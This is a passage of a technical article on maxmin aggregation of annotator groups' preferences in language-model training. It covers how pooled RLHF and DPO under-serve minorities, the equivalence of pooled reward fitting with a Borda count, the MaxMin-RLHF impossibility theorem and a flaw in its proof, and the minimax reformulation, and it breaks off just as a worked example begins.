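# Maxmin aggregation of diverse human preferences in language model training, and its cost in average performance

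## How models are trained on preferences, and the rules for combining them

Maxmin aggregation is a method of training one language model for people with different preferences. Developers usually train a model on the pooled judgments of many annotators, so majority preferences outweigh minority ones. With maxmin aggregation, the developer instead sorts annotators into groups, estimates how well the model serves each group, and trains it to do better by whichever group it serves worst. Welfare economists have argued over the rule for decades, and researchers first applied it to language-model training in 2024.

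### From annotators' choices to a trained model

The usual way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, which had until then been trained only to predict the next piece of internet text. The researchers hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

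The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate them. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which all later steps start from.

In the second step the model produces several answers to the same prompt and annotators choose among them. From these choices (on about 33,000 prompts, in OpenAI's case) the developer fits a reward model: a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a score to response $y$ to prompt $x$. Fitting it takes some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

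$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, annotators pick each half the time. A gap of 1 means that they pick the better one about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developer then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

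$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is large when the reward model gives the rejected response the higher score. Nothing in the formula records who made the choice. If 70 annotators prefer one response and 30 the other, the best-fitting gap is the same as for 100 identical people who each waver and pick the first response 70% of the time.

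The third step is reinforcement learning. The model is now a policy, $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability for a given prompt. The developer adjusts it to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) penalty, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model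 can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone would concentrate the policy on a few high-scoring responses.

The strength $\beta$ matters a good deal. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 1. With $\beta=1$ the trained policy gives the better one about 2.7 times as often. With $\beta=0.1$ it gives it about 22,000 times as often. A modest lead in reward can become near-total dominance in what the model writes.

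Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. They turn the closed form around, so that the reward is written in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)/\beta=\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ would be expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss

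$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning or sampling new text during training. DPO is simpler to run, but it does not address disagreement between people, because it uses the same triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, which do not record who made each choice.

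In 2022, RLHF worked well enough that annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the training reflected mostly the preferences of their own labellers and researchers. Labellers who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as much, which is somewhat reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues left for later work the question of how the models perform on prompts where people disagree.

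### Why annotators disagree

Pooling annotators' judgments corrects for carelessness, since errors cancel in a large enough sample, but much of the disagreement seems to have other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

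They then read samples of these pairs and coded the causes, often more than one to a pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long, neither of which is objectively right. Unclear prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. When one prompt said to pretend to be a database server, one response described such a server, while the other printed a command prompt and stopped. Factual mistakes and broken output played a part in only 14% and 24%. These percentages come from small hand-coded samples, and the coders agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6), so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact figures.

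MultiPref allows a sharper test because two of the four annotators on each pair are crowdworkers and two are screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of those pairs, the crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners. Some of these disagreements could still be due to chance, since two people can easily make the same mistake, and the experts disagreed with each other on half of all the pairs in the dataset. But the result is at least consistent with different kinds of people wanting different things.

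A related task also provides evidence against carelessness. In the *HateXplain* dataset, annotators label posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlight the words that led them to that label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that the highlighted words overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (an average of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1) as between those who chose the same label (0.568). Annotators who disagreed had noticed much the same words but applied different thresholds for what counts as hateful or offensive.

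Preferences also vary among people who are not paid annotators. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples designed to represent each country. Participants were given everyday prompts and chose among responses that leaned traditional or secular, or that stressed security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country.

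These disagreements may not all be clashes of values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from rating data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Two annotators may also take "helpful" to mean different things, in which case the instructions need fixing and there may be no conflict to resolve.

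In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the MultiPref figure of 39%, which leaves out pairs where nobody felt strongly, is less affected by such inconsistency than a raw count of disagreements would be. Annotators' disagreement seems to mix stable differences with a good deal of noise, so any method for serving several groups would have to work with both.

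### Rules for turning many preferences into one choice

A developer can respond to genuine disagreement without settling it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys models that present a range of views, follow whichever perspective the user specifies, or reproduce the mix of answers found in a population. It also acknowledges that combining preferences into one target is useful when a system has to choose a single action. Maxmin is used in a similar situation, where everybody gets the same policy and someone must judge which policy is best.

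Suppose there are $K$ groups, and let $u_k(\pi)$ be the expected reward of group $k$ under policy $\pi$. A welfare rule ranks policies by looking only at the list $u_1,\dots,u_K$. The average rule, also called utilitarian, picks the policy with the highest mean utility; the mean can weight every group equally or weight groups by size, which counts every person equally. The Nash rule picks the highest product $u_1 \times \dots \times u_K$, with utilities measured as positive gains over some baseline. Maxmin, the egalitarian rule, picks the policy whose lowest utility is highest:

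$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{k}\,u_k(\pi)$$

Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off group, then the one after that, and so on.

The four rules can easily part ways. In this invented example there are three groups of equal size and four candidate policies.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 90 | 1 |
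| Q | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | 147 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.0 | 112 | 4 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 100 | 4 |

The average rule selects P, which is very good for A and B but nearly worthless to C. Nash selects Q. Maxmin ranks R and S equally, while leximin ranks S higher because its second-lowest utility is 5 and R's is 4. The worst-off group also changes with the policy. It is C under P, Q and S, but A and B tie for worst off under R.

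Voting rules don't need utilities. In a majority comparison, the option that more people prefer beats the other. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the highest total wins. Both rules would choose P here, but they can disagree. If three voters rank X over Y over Z and two rank Y over Z over X, X beats each rival by three votes to two, while Y wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Ordinary language model training already resembles a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews a proof that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to people with differing preferences implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, so a developer who pools annotators this way is using a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

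These rules require very different amounts of information. Majority comparison and Borda need only rankings. The average rule needs utility differences that are comparable across groups, so that a gain of 2 for A can offset a loss of 1 for C. Nash needs a meaningful zero for each group but no common unit. Maxmin and leximin need utility levels that are comparable across groups, so that C, at 3, can be judged worse off than A, at 7. A policy produces a range of responses whose rewards must be averaged before groups are compared, so differences in reward within each group must also be meaningful.

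Changing group C's utilities shows how much the chosen policy can depend on their zero point and scale. Adding 3 to all of them leaves the average rule's choice at P but moves Nash from Q to P and maxmin to Q. Doubling C's original utilities instead leaves Nash at Q but moves the average rule to R and maxmin to Q. Neither change affects the votes, because C still ranks the policies in the same order.

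Maxmin compares reward levels across groups, but annotators' choices do not determine those levels. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities nor the optimal policy for that reward. When each group has its own reward function, however, such a constant can determine which group counts as worst off.

### How maxmin came into language-model training

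Learned systems had used egalitarian objectives before. An and Du mention *Learning to Elect*, a 2021 paper by Anil and Bao, who trained neural networks as voting rules to maximise either average or egalitarian welfare. For RLHF the starting point is Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Having proved an impossibility theorem about what a single reward model can do for a distinctive minority, they looked to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, for another objective. They took up what they call the egalitarian rule, citing a 2017 work by the economist Amartya Sen, and wrote it into the third step of RLHF:

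$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Unlike the ordinary objective, this one has a separate reward function $r_k$ for each group and takes the minimum expected reward over groups. The KL penalty is the same for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues state the egalitarian rule as maximising the minimum utility of all individuals, but their objective takes the minimum over groups, so a person whom the model serves badly gets no special weight if the rest of their group is content.

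## What pooling annotators does to a minority

The impossibility theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues starts from a simple fact about pooled data. Suppose group $k$ supplies a share $\eta_k$ of all the judgments and picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p_k$. A judgment drawn at random from the whole dataset then favours $y_1$ with probability

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_k \eta_k\,p_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

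The choice probability in pooled data is a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, and a reward model trained on that data can learn only this average. Each group's weight is its share of the judgments rather than its share of the people, so an annotator who labels twice as many pairs counts twice as much.

### What the reward model learns

Take one pair of responses, A and B, and write $\Delta$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. If a share $p$ of the pooled judgments favours A, the Bradley-Terry loss is

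$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which means $\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Now suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9, while the other 20% choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, so the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$, which matches neither group. A reward model trained on the large group alone would put A ahead by $\ln 9=2.20$, and one trained on the small group alone would put B ahead by the same amount.

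Pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities rather than their rewards, which is why the pooled reward gap is 1.05 when the size-weighted average of the two groups' gaps would be 1.32. The winner is the same either way here, but it can differ in other cases. Suppose the 80% only mildly prefer A (a gap of 0.85, so they pick it 70% of the time) and the 20% strongly prefer B (a gap of 6). The average gap now favours B, yet A still gets 56% of the pooled judgments. The small group already picks B more than 99% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the pooled result.

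With three or more responses, a single reward model usually can't fit the pooled preferences exactly. Adding a response C to the first example shows this. The large group ranks C as far below B as B is below A, and the small group has the opposite preferences. The pooled data favour A over B 74% of the time, B over C 74% and A over C 79%. Matching the first two figures requires reward gaps of about 1.05 each, which add up to 2.09 and would put A over C at 89%. If annotators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model predicts about 69% for the neighbouring pairs and 84% for A over C. The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues assumes that the pooled model matches the average on every pair, which is exact for a single pair and otherwise an approximation.

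### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

The reinforcement learning step can widen the majority's lead. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the closed form of the best policy puts them in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=e^{\Delta/\beta}=\left(\frac{0.74}{0.26}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$ the policy answers A 74% of the time, the same share as in the annotators' judgments. At $\beta=0.5$ it answers A 89% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives B about once in 35,000 answers, although more than a quarter of the judgments favoured B.

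*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse". In the simplest case, there is no penalty and the policy only maximises reward. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, that response has a slightly higher reward, so the policy gives it every time. With a penalty, the size of the majority matters too. At $\beta=0.1$, the 51% majority would get its answer only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 98% would take $\beta=0.01$.

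Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on the reference model. They show that the policy reproduces the reward model's proportions only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every response equally often, which no real language model does. For two responses at $\beta=1$, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds times the reward model's odds. If the reference model already gives A 90% of the time, the 74% in the example becomes 96%. If it gives A only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives A 24% of the time, even though the majority prefers A. In tests with the openly available models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually favoured one of two sampled responses overwhelmingly. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is due to length, because the probability of a response shrinks with every added word.

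Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the policy reproduces the reward model's proportions. Applying the bonus to every response ruined OPT-1.3B's text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that the reference model gives with reasonable probability. By their own measure, the gap between the policy's proportions and the reward model's then shrank by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. This prevents collapse but does little for the small group in the example. The policy has no information about who is asking, so members of the small group would still get A about three times in four, and members of the large group would get B about one time in four.

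### Compromises that pooled data hide

Pooling can also hide a response that would be acceptable to everyone. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and three responses. One group's rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other group's are 0, 1/2 and 1. When a developer pools the groups, every comparison splits 50:50, so the fitted reward is the same for all three responses. A chance imbalance in the sample can then push the policy towards A or C, which leaves one group with a reward of 0, even though B would give both groups 1/2. A developer who keeps the group labels can fit a reward function for each group and see that B is the compromise.

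The example depends on an exact tie. A policy that gives A and C half the time each also gives both groups 1/2 on average. So does a policy that gives all three responses equally often, which is what tied rewards would produce if the reference model gave the three equal probability. The harm is clearer when the groups differ in size. If the first group is 60% of the population, the pooled reward ranks A first, B second and C last. With $\beta$ low enough, the policy nearly always answers A, and the second group's average is close to 0.

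### Pooled training as a Borda count

With more responses, the Borda count that pooled training follows need not agree with the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, derive the link to Borda for any hidden context, their term for whatever affects a judgment but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity. For each of $n$ responses they define

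$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a\succ b)$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to a response in the set, averaged over all the responses, with the comparison of $a$ to itself counted as one half. Apart from a change of scale, it is the usual Borda count. They show that the fitted reward of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $\text{BC}(a)$ is higher than $\text{BC}(b)$.

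The reason is fairly short. At the lowest point of the loss, the number of wins that the reward model predicts for each response must equal the number it actually had:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a\succ b)$$

The left side rises with $r(a)$ and is the same function for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a reward function that can take any values, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real pairs usually come from a language model, which produces some responses far more often than others. The argument still holds if the model samples the two responses independently, but each win is then weighted by how often the model produces the losing response.

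An example from their appendix has the following utilities, with the population divided here into three groups.

| Group | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A 60% majority prefers X to either alternative, and X also has the highest average utility. But pooled training ranks Y first, because Y beats Z by 90 to 10 while X beats Z by only 60 to 40. If annotators never saw Z, X would come first. So pooling favours the majority's choice when there are two responses, but with more it can rank another response first, depending on which responses the developer collected. Here the 30% group benefits, since it gets a utility of 3 from Y and 0 from X. A maxmin rule would choose Z, whose lowest utility for any group is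 2, but average utility would be considerably lower.

The Borda count also ignores strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average percentile at which people rank a response among the alternatives, so it is the same whether someone prefers their favourite slightly or vastly. Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. The average rule would keep the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

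Pooling is safer when disagreement is only noise. If each person's departure from the average utility is random and follows the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking and the average-utility ranking agree. The two rankings can differ when a response divides people by a stable characteristic such as income.

No method of fitting the same data would fix this in general. Suppose everyone values one response at 0, while half the population values another at 3 and the other half values it at −1. The second response is better on average. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average. In both cases, if people always choose what they prefer, the comparisons split 50:50, so the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Group labels don't help, because each half makes the same choices in both. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are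 Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers the related problem of ranking language models by average utility, and proposes using repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task. If people's choices are somewhat random, repetition reveals how often a person picks each option, and so how strongly they prefer it, which a single comparison per user cannot reveal. Researchers use a ratio called distortion to measure how much average utility a learned policy can lose in the worst case.

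Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real judgments, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, so the hidden context was the instruction they received rather than who they were. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. When they ranked responses by the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. This method resembles maxmin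 and needs no group labels, but it guards against disagreement about each response separately and doesn't track how well any group fares overall.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the distance between pooled and group preferences into a bound on how badly a single reward model must serve some group. They assume that rewards are linear, $r_\phi(y,x)=\langle\phi,\psi(y,x)\rangle$. Here $\psi(y,x)$ is a vector of numerical features of the prompt and response, with length at most $D$, and $\phi$ is the vector of weights on those features. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled data and $\phi_k$ the weights that fit group $k$. Their Lemma 1 states that

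$$\|\phi^*-\phi_k\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_k)}{4D},\qquad \epsilon=\text{TV}(p_k,p_j)-\max_{i\neq k}\text{TV}(p_i,p_j)>0$$

TV is the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, it is the difference between the two probabilities, which is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ in the 80:20 example. Group $j$ is another group used for comparison, and $\epsilon$ is how much farther group $k$ is from $j$ than any other group is. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

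The factor $1-\eta_k$ comes from the averaging. In the 80:20 example, the pooled probability of 0.74 is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ away from the large group's probability and $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ away from the small group's. The smaller a group's share, the farther the pooled reward model is from that group's preferences.

Theorem 1 extends the bound to the trained policy. Let $F_k(\pi)$ be the expected reward of group $k$ under policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty, $\pi_k$ the policy that makes it highest, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ the best policy for the pooled reward. Chakraborty and colleagues define the alignment gap as the difference between the two values, and state that

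$$F_k(\pi_k)-F_k(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_k)}{D^2}$$

Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi$, where the rows of $\Psi$ are the feature vectors. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. The constant $L_\pi$ limits how fast $\log\pi$ can change as $\pi$ changes, and equals $1/c$ if no response has a probability below $c$.

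The proof doesn't quite establish this formula. In their Appendix E, Chakraborty and colleagues first derive a lower bound on the gap of $\frac{\lambda_\psi}{4L_\pi\beta^2}\|\phi^*-\phi_k\|^2$ and then substitute Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_k)^2/16D^2$, but they square only the $4D$ and not $\epsilon(1-\eta_k)$. That factor is less than 1, so squaring it weakens the bound. In the example, it falls from 0.64 to 0.41 for the small group and from 0.16 to 0.026 for the large group. Earlier steps also omit the square on $L_\pi$ and the normalising constant $Z(x)$. Even a corrected bound would be tiny in practice, because a typical paragraph of text has a minute probability under any language model, which makes $L_\pi$ enormous.

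The qualitative claim survives, because the gap has an exact formula. Rearranging the closed form of the optimal policy gives, for any policy $\pi$ and averaging over prompts,

$$F_k(\pi_k)-F_k(\pi)=\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_k\big]$$

This is zero only if $\pi$ is the policy group $k$ would choose for itself. The table applies the formula to the 80:20 example, with a reference model that gives A and B equally often. It also includes a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B.

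| Policy | Share of answers that are A | Gap for the 80% group | Gap for the 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, $\beta=1$ | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Even split, $\beta=1$ | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pooled reward, $\beta=0.1$ | over 99.99% | under 0.001 | 2.20 |
| Even split, $\beta=0.1$ | 50% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The 80% group has a gap too. The theorem covers any group that is farther from some other group than every other group is, and the group's size affects only the size of the bound. In the appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues define the minority by distance rather than number, so a large group with unusual preferences could qualify. With two groups, the distance is the same both ways, so the theorem applies to both. A small group with middling preferences may fall outside the theorem. If three groups choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle group is never the farthest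 from either of the others, and pooling could serve it perfectly.

The theorem alone is not enough to justify maxmin, because a maxmin policy is also a single policy for everybody. Whenever two groups' best policies differ, any shared policy leaves at least one of them with a gap. Maxmin would choose the even split in the table if each group's preferred answer had a reward of 2.20 and its other answer 0. That split makes the two gaps equal but raises the average gap per person at $\beta=1$ from 0.31 to 0.51. Whether the small group's gain justifies the large group's loss is a question of fairness outside the theorem's scope.

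### Experiments with unequal groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooling first on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the 20% wanted. This happened even though a review can be both positive and short, and neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

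The mixture formula explains much of this. If the 80% always pick the more positive review and are indifferent to length, and the 20% always pick the shorter one and are indifferent to tone, then the more positive of two equally long reviews wins 90% of comparisons, and the shorter of two equally positive reviews wins 60%. The fitted reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, so brevity should still count after pooling, but much less than positivity.

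In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the balance between two groups with opposed tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on each mixture and measured how often it predicted the choices of test users from each group.

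| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Mean of the two groups | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the reward model's accuracy per person is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, even though its accuracy for the minority has fallen below chance. A developer who checked only the per-person figure could easily miss the problem. About three quarters of the minority's loss occurs by 2:1. That makes sense because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Once one group is clearly larger, the reward model gives that group's preferred response the higher score on most disputed pairs, and a bigger majority widens the score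 gaps but changes the order of few pairs. The policies trained on these mixtures also tended to serve the minority worse as the ratio rose. But one language model generated both groups' preferences from one-sentence instructions, so these groups are probably more uniform and more sharply opposed than human ones.

*PAFO* (2026) assumes this pattern. It treats a reward model trained on mixed data as the majority's model and fine-tunes copies of it on each minority's judgments.

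A more recent experiment is harder to interpret, though it looks like further support. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Each rater had an assigned preference for concise, detailed or technical answers and followed it 80 to 85% of the time. The researchers first fitted one reward model, a logistic regression on numerical representations of the text, to all the raters' choices. They then sorted the raters into three clusters by their choices and fitted a separate model to each cluster. They didn't train a language model on any of these rewards.

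Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with separate ones, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majority preferences dominate pooled training, and they call one group the majority and the other two minorities. But all three groups had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why one did better. The single model's accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing. With a quarter of the raters held out for testing, there were only about 240 test comparisons, so 46.9% is within the normal range for a model that had learned nothing useful. The experiment suggests that separate reward models predict people with conflicting tastes much better than a shared one, but it doesn't test whether a group is served worse because it is small.

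## What the maxmin objective selects

Separate reward models estimate each group's preferences but don't determine which single policy to train. The maxmin objective of Chakraborty and colleagues selects the policy that maximizes the lowest expected group reward $u_k(\pi)$ minus the KL penalty. The minimum is awkward to work with because the worst-off group can change whenever the policy does. An equivalent problem replaces the minimum with a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, and the weights show how much influence each group has.

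### From a minimum to a weighted sum

The lowest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the lowest number. So let $\lambda_k$ be the weight on group $k$, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Maxmin then becomes a contest in which the developer picks a policy to raise the weighted sum and an imaginary opponent picks weights to lower it:

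$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_k\lambda_k u_k(\pi)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}=\min_{\lambda}\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_k\lambda_k u_k(\pi)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}$$

The two sides are equal, so it doesn't matter whether the policy or the weights are chosen first. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because the objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy's probabilities. The result is exact if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, which a neural network can only approximate.

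On the right-hand side, the developer finds the best policy for fixed weights. That is ordinary RLHF with the single reward $r_\lambda=\sum_k\lambda_k r_k$, so the usual closed form applies:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\lambda_k r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Substituting this policy into the objective gives $G(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]$, the best value the developer can reach with those weights. The least favourable weights, $\lambda^*$, minimise $G$, and the maxmin policy is $\pi_{\lambda^*}$. In many other methods for balancing several rewards, the developer chooses the weights in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that maxmin is the same problem with an added minimisation over the weights.

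They also write the solution in terms of the policies $\pi_k$ that each group would choose for itself:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k^*}$$

Wang and colleagues first put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which can change the weights but not the form of the policy. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a group with substantial weight can come close to vetoing a response. Suppose one group's policy gives a response 90% of the time and another's gives it once in 10,000 times. With equal weights, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.9% before rescaling, whereas a simple average of the two policies would give it 45%.

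All groups with positive weight have the same expected reward. The derivative of $G$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $u_k(\pi_\lambda)$, group $k$'s expected reward under the current policy. If two groups with positive weight had different expected rewards, moving some weight from the better-off group to the worse-off one would reduce $G$, so the weights would not be the least favourable. A group can have zero weight only if its expected reward is at least as high as that of the groups with positive weight, and its preferences then don't affect the policy. This assumes that a reward of 0.5 means the same for every group, which annotators' choices alone can't establish.

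The weights in these formulas depend only on the groups' rewards, the reference model and $\beta$, whereas a group's influence in pooled training depends on its share of the population. The policy therefore stays the same if a group shrinks from 20% of the population to 2%, or if the developer splits a group into two with identical rewards. A group's size still affects how accurately a developer can estimate its rewards from data.

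### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that the reference model gives each of them a third of the time.

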